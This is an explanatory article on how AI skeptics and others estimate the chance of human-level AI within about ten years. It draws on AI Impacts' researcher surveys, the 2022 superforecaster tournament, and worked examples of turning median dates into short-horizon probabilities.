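# Near-term probabilities of human-level AI given by skeptics

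## Who counts as a skeptic, and how a date becomes a probability

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasts of its arrival range from the next year or two to never. People who expect a long wait, or who think the field has taken a wrong turn, are usually called skeptics. Many of them still give human-level AI some chance of arriving within about ten years of the forecast. This short-horizon probability may be more useful to anyone planning for the 2030s than the year a forecaster thinks most likely.

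Skeptics' probabilities for near-term human-level AI come from surveys of AI researchers, panels and tournaments of forecasters, and interviews with and essays by individual critics. These figures are hard to compare because writers use "skeptic" for people who disagree with one another, and because forecasters often give a date rather than the probability a planner needs.

### Three doubts under one name

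A person can doubt that human-level AI is near, that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) lead to it, or that it would be dangerous. These doubts often appear together in the literature, but none entails another. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts objections to worrying about AI, including "Too Far", "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" and "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Grouping these objections suits the paper's purpose because each is a reason to put off work on safety. But the grouping doesn't help establish when skeptics expect human-level AI, since someone who raises only the objection about catastrophe may expect it next year.

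Whether a timeline counts as skeptical depends largely on the audience. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI agents would need about ten years before they could work like a hired employee or intern. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, called this a sobering assessment. Karpathy answered that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI". In a post quoted by Dan Schwarz of the forecasting group FutureSearch, he described himself as five to ten times more pessimistic than people at an AI house party in San Francisco, but still optimistic next to "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". So he declines the label, although he doubts that AGI is as near as much of his industry believes. Others are much more skeptical, and one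 essay is titled *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts himself among the better-known AI skeptics. His main doubt is that more data and computing power will turn LLMs into human-level AI. He thinks the field needs new ideas and that LLMs will survive as one tool among many in hybrid systems. He therefore expects a long wait, writing that AGI will come, "just not soon". Someone can doubt that AGI is near without doubting LLMs. Karpathy, for example, expects a decade of hard work but thinks most of it will build on LLMs. Someone could also think LLMs are a dead end and expect another method to succeed within five years.

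In *Not on the Best Path*, Leah Hoffmann introduces Marcus more narrowly, as a skeptic of generative AI. In the newsletter Understanding AI, skeptics are instead people who think AI is "practically useless". Its author places himself in the middle and does not think human-level AI is very close.

Critics of LLMs disagree about how dangerous AI is. Marcus holds that LLMs are already dangerous because they are unreliable, wants a global treaty, and complains that Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of LLMs, plays down the risks. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that most people who doubt superintelligence will ever exist still give it a small chance, usually above zero, and typically agree that it could do harm if it came. By contrast, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used the label "AI skeptic" for members of a group that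 thought an AI-caused catastrophe unlikely but gave a median 90 percent chance of powerful AI by 2100. The researchers chose that label, and one member of the group objected that they were concerned about the risk too.

### Human-level AI, AGI, HLMI and FAOL

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers the term "human-level AI" because it is loose. It works as a name for the whole subject, but a numerical forecast can be understood only with the definition the forecaster had in mind.

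Most forecasters use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define it differently from one question to the next. Karpathy uses the definition he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. He points out that people now exclude physical work, which he considers a major concession because, by his rough guess, only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists many more definitions. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work, and another requires it to match or beat the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks. Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher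 Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that current systems count as AGI. Ord uses a somewhat stricter definition but grants that the point is debatable.

Two further terms come from the surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts runs. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has the exact wording:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents leave aside tasks in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and judge feasibility rather than adoption.
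- Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when engineers could automate every occupation, using machines that do the work at lower cost and to a higher standard than people do.

A radiologist's job shows how these definitions differ. Suppose a system reads scans, writes reports and answers surgeons' questions as well as a good radiologist, but costs twice as much per case and cannot take a tissue sample with a needle. If it did equally well at all other intellectual work, it would be human-level AI in the loose sense, and AGI for anyone who leaves out physical tasks. It would fail Karpathy's original definition because it cannot take the sample, and it would fail HLMI for that reason and because it costs more than the radiologist.

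Suppose the price falls by 90% and another company builds a robot for the needle work. The occupation of radiologist would then satisfy FAOL. If engineers could do the same for every other occupation, using thousands of separate machines, FAOL would have arrived without AGI in Karpathy's sense, a single system that a person could turn to for any task.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once predicted the end of radiology as a profession. Karpathy considers that prediction badly wrong. He says computer vision became very good at reading images, but the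 number of radiologists kept growing because the job is messy and involves patients.

HLMI and FAOL both belong to the earliest of these stages, but secondary accounts sometimes get this wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's definition requires only that machines "could be built". They also attribute to the 2023 survey an older, easier definition of HLMI, which requires machines only to do most human professions as well as a typical human. These errors matter because wording has a large effect on the answers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation, but the 2023 respondents put FAOL 69 years later than HLMI.

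### Curves, medians and ten-percent dates

A complete forecast is a curve showing, for each future year, the chance that human-level AI has arrived by then. The curve starts near zero, never falls, and levels off at the chance that human-level AI ever arrives, which for some skeptics is well below 100 percent. The median date is the year the curve reaches 50 percent, and the ten-percent date is the year it reaches 10 percent. The short-horizon probability is the height of the curve ten years out.

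Ord illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of early arrival dates. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median date is 2030, with a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2050, so quoting only 2028 or only 2030 leaves out most of his forecast.

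Surveys collect points on the curve in two ways. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed-years questions) and asked others how many years would pass before the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 percent (fixed-probabilities questions). It then fitted a curve from the gamma family, a standard set of shapes for waiting times, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves into one pooled forecast. People who answered with years never gave a ten-year chance, so their share of the pooled ten-year figure comes from the fitting. Gamma curves also always climb to 100 percent eventually, so the fitting treats HLMI as certain to arrive even for respondents who think it may never come.

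A stated probability is one the forecaster gave, and an implied probability is one that someone else derives from the forecaster's other figures using an added assumption. Some numbers are neither. For example, when Marcus writes that society should prepare even if there is only a 5 percent chance that he is wrong about diminishing returns from LLMs, he is arguing for precaution, not forecasting AGI. The probability implied by a date depends on what the date represents. Karpathy spoke of "about a decade", which Roytburg reported as at least a decade. If ten years is his median, the implied chance of arrival within ten years is 50 percent, but if it is the least he expects, the chance is much lower.

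### From a median to a ten-year probability

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives only a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. Her probability that it arrives by 2036 depends on how she spreads the 50 percent probability of arrival by 2050 over those 24 years.

The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance $p$, where $p$ is the chance of arrival in a given year if human-level AI has not arrived before. The chance of still waiting after 24 years is then $(1-p)^{24}$. At the median this equals one half, which makes $p$ about 2.8 percent. After ten years the chance of still waiting is

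$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.5^{10/24} \approx 0.75,$$

and the implied probability of arrival by 2036 is about 25 percent.

She may instead believe that researchers have several hard problems to solve first, so that arrival next year is nearly out of the question and becomes likelier as time goes on. Let the yearly chance start at zero and rise in proportion to the time elapsed. The accumulated chance then grows with the square of the time, just as the area under a straight line rising from zero does. Ten years is 10/24 of the way to the median, and the square of 10/24 is about 0.174:

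$$0.5^{(10/24)^2} \approx 0.5^{0.174} \approx 0.89.$$

The implied probability by 2036 is now about 11 percent, less than half the earlier figure, from the same median.

| Arrival by | Constant yearly chance | Yearly chance rising with time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 11% | 2% |
| 2036 | 25% | 11% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2074 | 75% | 94% |

Her ten-percent date moves as well, from less than four years away to a little over nine.

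A median of 2050 implies only that her probability for 2036 is at most 50 percent, so it could fall outside the range of 11 to 25 percent. With that median, she might give present methods a 40 percent chance of success by 2036 and expect a very long wait if they fail. Or she might instead be certain that human-level AI will not arrive before 2040.

Ord has published enough of his forecast to check the two assumptions against it. He forecasts transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, twelve years off. With that median, a constant yearly chance gives a 25 percent probability of arrival within five years, and a rising one gives 11 percent. Ord's own figure is about 1 in 5. For arrival within three years, the assumptions give 16 and 4 percent, and he gives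 10. His near-term estimates fall between the two, but he allows for much longer waits than either. He gives a 10 percent chance to a wait of more than a century, while the constant yearly chance gives 10 percent to a wait of more than about 40 years, and the rising one to a wait of more than about 22.

If a forecaster's median date assumes that human-level AI will eventually arrive, the probability it implies must be multiplied by the chance that it arrives at all. If the imagined forecaster's 2050 median rests on that assumption and she gives arrival an 80 percent chance, her 25 percent for 2036 becomes 20, and her 11 percent becomes 9.

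## Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running forecasts of human-level AI by people who work on AI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, the pooled forecast reached a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2027. The individual answers show that this date depends heavily on the respondents who expected HLMI soonest, and that many others saw no chance of it arriving within ten years.

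### Who answers, and what they answer

AI Impacts writes individually to researchers who published at leading venues in the preceding year. In 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered. In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues and collected 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe that round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, around 20,000 people received invitations in 2023 and 15 percent took part.

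AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. The researchers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. They think the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the researchers find people to invite.

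No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. The 2023 survey randomly assigned people either the HLMI question, which 1,714 answered, or the FAOL question, which 774 answered. It also randomly assigned each person either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions throughout. A large gap between two groups' answers therefore almost certainly comes from the questions rather than from differences between the people.

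HLMI is about tasks and FAOL is about occupations, but the two questions also differ in their set-up. People who forecast HLMI are first told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers are conditional. If a researcher gives HLMI a 30 percent chance by some year on that assumption, and also sees a 10 percent chance of a disruption that would rule it out, her overall probability is 27 percent. People who forecast FAOL get no such instruction. They first estimate when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and estimate when that will happen, before answering the question about all occupations.

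The instruction about science may help to explain why the FAOL dates are so much later, but it can't account for much of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the pooled FAOL forecast reaches 20 percent in 2051, when the HLMI forecast is already above 50 percent. Disruption alone could explain the difference only if respondents expected at least a 60 percent chance, by mid-century, of a catastrophe bad enough to prevent full automation. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest other explanations. Working through particular jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may think of physical work only when a question mentions occupations, or may take FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, although the wording rules this out. The researchers do not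 know which explanation is right.

### The dates in four rounds

The table gives the median dates from every round and the ten-percent dates that Grace and colleagues report for 2022 and 2023. The respondent counts are from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on the series.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
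| 2016 | 352 | — | 2061 | — | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | — | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | — | 2042 | — | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first gave the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059. It became 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning, and both years are still in circulation.)

The median HLMI date hardly moved in the six years before ChatGPT, then became 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The median FAOL date moved later between 2016 and 2022, and earlier afterwards. Grace and colleagues note that the ten-percent date for FAOL was later in 2023 than in 2016, although the median was earlier. Compared with the researchers surveyed in 2016, those surveyed in 2023 were therefore more confident that full automation would come by the early 22nd century, but less inclined to think it might come very soon.

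Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a ten percent chance of arriving moved from 2029 to 2027. The wait, measured from the date of each survey, fell from about seven years to about four, a larger proportional drop than the fall in the median wait from 37 years to 24.

A constant yearly chance, the simplest way of turning a median into a short-horizon probability, fits the early part of the 2023 curves surprisingly well. On that assumption the wait for 10 percent is about 15 percent as long as the wait for 50 percent:

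$$\frac{\ln 0.9}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.152.$$

The 2023 medians were 24 years away for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 years away for full automation of labor (FAOL). Multiplying these by 0.152 gives a little under four years and about fourteen years, which match the published dates of 2027 and 2037. For HLMI in 2022, the same rule gives 2028, one year before the published date.

Applying the rule to the 2024 medians gives a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 or 2028 and of FAOL by about 2036. The implied chance by the end of 2034, ten years after the survey, is about 32 percent for HLMI and 9 percent for FAOL. The respondents might not endorse these figures, but the gap shows how much the same experts' apparent estimate of human-level AI depends on which question is used.

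Articles that report a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2024 preprint and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### What individual researchers answered in 2023

The raw answers to the fixed-years questions are the most direct evidence of how likely researchers think human-level AI is in the near term, because respondents typed in the probabilities themselves. Adamczewski ranked the answers from lowest to highest. In the table, 15 percent of respondents gave the 15th percentile answer or a lower one, and 15 percent gave the 85th percentile answer or a higher one.

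| Chance of arrival | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

At least 15 percent of the researchers who gave a ten-year probability for HLMI gave zero, as did at least half of those who gave one for FAOL. If the random split was about even, roughly 130 people gave zero for HLMI and 190 for FAOL. A zero for ten years doesn't necessarily mean never, since the 15th-percentile answer for HLMI rises to 4 percent at twenty years. But at least 15 percent of the FAOL group still gave zero for fifty years.

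The median member of the HLMI group gives HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, so most of the group are not strong skeptics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes another survey, in which over three-quarters of AI researchers believed that scaling up current methods would not be enough for AGI. A researcher can believe this and still expect somebody to find the missing methods by the 2040s.

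When AI Impacts gave respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, they predicted HLMI sooner than respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group's median answers were 5 years for a 10 percent chance and 20 years for a 50 percent chance. The second group's median answers reached 10 percent at 10 years and 50 percent at 40 years, twice as long in each case. For FAOL, the median answers in years were 40 for a 10 percent chance and 70 for a 50 percent chance.

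Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and weight them equally. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents say when the chance will reach 10 percent, so a skeptic who thinks it never will has no obvious answer. Some respondents seem to have entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 10 percent chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years, compared with a median of 40.

Respondents may not realize how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44 percent answered "not much" and only 10 percent answered "a lot".

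### From three answers to a published curve

AI Impacts makes its pooled forecast by fitting a gamma curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. A gamma curve gives the chance of arrival within $t$ years as

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx .$$

The number $k$ sets the shape. With $k=1$ the yearly chance is constant, and with a larger $k$ the curve stays low for longer before it climbs. The number $\theta$ stretches the curve over a shorter or longer period, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability come to 100 percent. For each person, a computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve closest to the three answers $p_1, p_2, p_3$ at times $t_1, t_2, t_3$, by making this sum as small as possible:

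$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i-F(t_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points, but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the fitted curve passes through two of a respondent's answers and misses the third. One researcher put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90 percent, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. This reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in five thousand. Similar errors occur at the 10 percent end. These errors mostly average out across hundreds of people. When Adamczewski used a more flexible curve that passes through all three answers, the pooled forecast barely changed.

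The second step matters more. For every future year, AI Impacts takes the ordinary average of all the respondents' probabilities. If there are $n$ respondents and $F_j$ is the curve of respondent $j$, the published line is

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}F_j(t),$$

and the ten-percent date is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 0.10.

Suppose five imaginary researchers give ten-year probabilities for HLMI of 50, 25, 10, 4 and 0 percent. Their median is 10 percent and their mean is 17.8 percent, close to the real figures of 10 and 18.3. For simplicity, the first four each assume a constant yearly chance. Eli, the fifth, writes zero for every year on the form, and his fitted curve stays close enough to zero for the next century to be treated as zero here.

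| | 5 years | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 29% | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| Ben | 13% | 25% | 68% | 94% |
| Chen | 5% | 10% | 34% | 65% |
| Dana | 2% | 4% | 15% | 34% |
| Eli | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean** | **10%** | **18%** | **42%** | **59%** |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** | **34%** | **65%** |

The average forecast reaches 10 percent after five years, although three of the five people put the chance by then at 5 percent or less. Chen, whose forecast is the median, reaches 10 percent only after ten years. Ana contributes nearly six of the ten percentage points in the year-five average, Ben about three, and the other three people one and a half combined.

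The mean is higher than the median at early dates because no one can give a probability below zero. When most people give a small chance, a skeptic can lower the mean by only a few points, but an enthusiast can raise it by a lot. If Ana leaves the group, the ten-percent date moves from five years to a little over ten, but if Eli leaves, it moves only to about four.

At late dates such as year 100, however, most of the group think arrival is likely, and Eli's zero pulls the average below the median. The survey data show the same pattern. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the pooled FAOL forecast does not reach 80 percent until 2843, because a minority of respondents give full automation almost no chance even over very long periods.

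### Whose ten percent it is

The percentiles put bounds on how much different groups contributed to the 2023 mean. At least 15 percent of the people who gave a ten-year probability for HLMI answered 50 percent or more, contributing at least 7.5 of the mean's 18.3 percentage points. The lower half contributed at most 3.5 points, because at least 15 percent of the whole group answered zero and the other 35 percent answered no more than 10 percent each. For FAOL, everyone in the lower half answered zero, so the mean of 6 percent came entirely from the upper half.

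Skeptics' answers are at the lower end of the distribution, where the probabilities given for HLMI within ten years run from zero to a few percent. It would be wrong to cite the 2027 date as a figure that skeptical researchers accept or as the view of a typical respondent.

Other ways of combining the answers give skeptics more influence, but each has problems. Adamczewski considers taking the geometric mean of the odds (for two people, the square root of the product of their odds) instead of averaging the probabilities. If one person says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary average is 5.5 percent. If the second person instead says 0.1 percent, a tenth as much, the average falls only to 5.05 percent. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2 percent to 1.0 percent. This method fails on the ESPAI data because a single answer of exactly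 zero makes the result zero, however many people disagree.

One repair is to cap the extremes, for example by counting every answer below 1 percent as 1 percent and every answer above 99 percent as 99 percent. Adamczewski tried different caps and found that roughly 10 and 90 percent would reproduce the ordinary average that AI Impacts publishes. The published average is therefore close to what one would get by using odds but counting answers of zero or 1 percent as 10 percent. He thinks this cap is too extreme, especially since the fixed-probabilities form asks respondents for their 10 and 90 percent dates.

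It isn't obvious that answers of 0 deserve more weight than averaging probabilities gives them. A respondent who enters 0 may have a considered argument that HLMI within a decade is impossible, or may only mean that it isn't worth worrying about. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could make the respondent think it likely. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of these answers, but it also discounts careful skeptics who mean it when they say 1 percent.

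Adamczewski's summary uses the median across respondents and gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight, because he considers the two questions to describe nearly the same event. The resulting probability of human-level AI reaches 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. He says he has very low confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean. The spread he reports around the median is more useful for locating the skeptics. For arrival by 2048, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1 percent chance and a quarter gave more than 60 percent. These figures depend on fitted curves, since nobody answered a question about 2048, and some of the spread comes from differences in question wording. Even so, they suggest that a sizeable minority of publishing AI researchers, if asked in 2023, would have put the chance of human-level AI by 2033 at well under 1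 percent, at least under the stricter reading of the question.

### When a ten-percent date passes

In the 2023 survey, at least 15 percent of the researchers who gave a date for a 10 percent chance of HLMI put it within two years, or by October 2025. Machines that do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers did not exist then and do not exist in October 2026. The pooled date for a 10 percent chance is 2027.

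If 2027 ends without HLMI, that would be consistent with the researchers' forecast, because a 10 percent chance of arrival by a given date leaves a 90 percent chance of non-arrival. Even over seven consecutive periods, each with a 10 percent chance of arrival, the probability that HLMI does not arrive is $0.9^7$, or about 48 percent.

If HLMI hasn't arrived by a single early date, that is only weak evidence for the skeptics over the enthusiasts. Suppose an observer starts with 20 percent of her confidence on each of the five imaginary researchers, and five years pass without HLMI. Ana had given that outcome a 71 percent chance and Eli had given it 100 percent, so the observer should shift some trust from Ana to Eli. Ana's share falls to 16 percent and Eli's rises to 22 percent.

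The forecasts for later years should also come down slightly. If a forecaster gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, and learned nothing else in the meantime, then at the end of 2027 her probability for 2047 would be

$$\frac{0.50-0.10}{1-0.10}\approx 0.44 .$$

In practice she would also learn the results of particular benchmarks, products and experiments between 2023 and 2027, which bear on her forecast much more than the fact that HLMI did not arrive. The survey also asked when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, and many of the predicted dates are soon enough to check.

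Scoring these forecasts also requires distinguishing HLMI from superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level machines. ESPAI respondents also separated the two, giving a median 10 percent chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI and a 60 percent chance within thirty. A researcher who gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within ten years may therefore give only about a 1 percent chance that HLMI arrives in that period and superintelligence follows within two years. The absence of superintelligence in the 2030s would be only weak evidence that she had been wrong or right about HLMI.

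### The researchers who did not answer

Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys never reply, and their views may differ from those of the people who do. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results by lead researcher Grace, objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, and that such people might not have opened the survey but would have answered differently if they had. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern that applies more directly to predicted dates, which is that people who volunteer to forecast AI progress may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

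AI Impacts replied to this kind of criticism in October 2025. It argued that a 15 percent response rate is not low for a survey of this size, since past research found that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get around 10 percent. The group pays participants and sends repeated reminders so that the sample does not consist only of enthusiasts. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95 percent of those who answered at least one reached the end.

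AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction. But they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84 percent as likely to take part. They expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the others, so correcting for their lower participation would make the pooled dates earlier.

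This reply is stronger on risk than on timing. The group's most persuasive check is limited to people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of extinction risk is 5 percent, the same as everyone else's, which is good evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the risk figures. But the check doesn't test whether researchers who think HLMI is far off were more likely to ignore the invitation. The invitation's vagueness doesn't rule that out either, because someone who finds all talk of AI's future tiresome could delete an email about "the future of AI progress" without opening it.

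AI Impacts mentions a very small informal poll in which about 10 percent of non-respondents seemed to have stayed away for reasons connected with their opinions, though it considers that figure unlikely. If the same share applied to the 2023 survey, it would amount to 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If all of them would have given HLMI no chance within ten years, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the mean ten-year probability would fall from 18.3 percent to about 17 percent. For the mean to fall below 10 percent in the same way, nearly half of all the invited researchers would have to be non-respondents who would have answered zero.

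## Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1 percent. AI Impacts' pooled forecast from the same year gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2029. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. Most of them don't work on AI. The researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys know the field, but most have no record as forecasters.

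The term "superforecaster" comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. As Henshall (2024) recounts in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003 and found that the forecasts were often no better than chance. His team later dominated a forecasting competition that a US intelligence agency launched in 2010, reportedly beating analysts with access to classified information by 30 percent. The team called its most consistently accurate members superforecasters. Their record covers forecasts up to about two years ahead. Ezra Karger, an economist who works with Tetlock, told Henshall that it is unclear whether they are as good on longer-range questions, such as when AGI will arrive.

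### How the tournament worked

Tetlock, Karger and Josh Rosenberg run the Forecasting Research Institute, which held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament's main subject was the chance of global catastrophe from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. The date of AGI was a side question among the 59 asked.

The tournament had 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts reverse the two numbers. Either count is consistent with the 78 superforecasters who answered a survey at the end. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AGI figures, because only a few dozen people answered those questions.

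Participants worked through four stages, in which they made forecasts individually, discussed and revised them in teams, and summarized their team's main arguments in a written rationale. The organizers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments, but they could not wait until 2100 to score the longest-range forecasts. For distant questions they therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting how other participants will answer. Someone who gives AGI by 2100 a 40 percent chance, but expects the others to say 75 percent, does best by predicting 75 percent. This method rewards understanding the other participants and gives people only an indirect reason to think hard about their own forecasts.

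Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed most people's idea of what language models could do. The superforecasters had seen GPT-3 and that summer's image generators, and several teams discussed them.

### Asking whether Nick Bostrom would call it AGI

The tournament's AGI question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander (2023) summarizes the resolution rule as "whatever Nick Bostrom says goes".

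The tournament probably appointed a judge because AGI has no agreed test. A checklist can include systems that nobody would call generally intelligent and exclude ones that everybody would. A judge who has thought about the subject for decades can assess the whole system. But each forecast then covers both whether AGI arrives and whether Bostrom says it has. One team listed the difficulty of convincing him among the reasons that the answer might stay no. Another cited his argument that people may be living in a simulation, whose operators might not allow AGI. Still, Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so participants who expected a yes late in the century must have been thinking more about AGI than about him.

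Hadshar reports the median answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The 2036 column is implied by the answers for 2030 and 2050.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2036 (implied) | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 4–7% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 11–18% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 20–22% | 46% | 87% |

"All experts" includes the five AI experts and people who study nuclear war, disease and catastrophic risk in general. The AI experts' 9 percent for 2030 shouldn't carry much weight because it comes from so few people. The superforecasters' 1 percent has a firmer basis, but they did not all agree. One rationale supported forecasts of 55 percent for 2030 and 100 percent for 2050.

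Other skilled forecasters also disagreed with the median. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave AGI a 31 percent chance by 2030. Its definition was a system that could pass for a highly capable human under hostile questioning, which may be easier than satisfying Bostrom, and its members had seen ChatGPT. Those differences could explain some of the thirtyfold gap, but the disagreement makes it hard to treat 1 percent as what any skilled forecaster would have concluded at the time.

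### From 2030 and 2050 to 2036

Nobody in the tournament gave a probability for 2036, so it has to come from the two dates on either side. The superforecasters' medians leave a 99 percent chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 and a 79.5 percent chance of none by the end of 2050. If the yearly chance is constant between those dates, the chance of still waiting after six of the twenty years is

$$0.99\times\left(\frac{0.795}{0.99}\right)^{6/20}\approx 0.927,$$

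and the implied probability of AGI by 2036 is about 7 percent.

This assumption has an odd consequence. A 1 percent chance over the eight years to 2030 is about 0.13 percent a year, while the years from 2030 to 2050 need about 1.1 percent a year. The yearly chance would have to jump almost ninefold on New Year's Day 2031. A gradual rise is more believable. Suppose that the chance of still waiting $t$ years after 2022 is

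$$0.99^{(t/8)^k}.$$

At $t=8$ this is 0.99 whatever the value of $k$. A $k$ of 1 would mean a constant yearly chance and a $k$ of 2 a yearly chance that grows in proportion to the time elapsed. Matching the 2050 figure, at $t=28$, takes a $k$ of about 2.5, which is a steeper rise than either. For 2036, at $t=14$, the formula gives

$$0.99^{(14/8)^{2.5}}\approx 0.96,$$

or a 4 percent chance of arrival.

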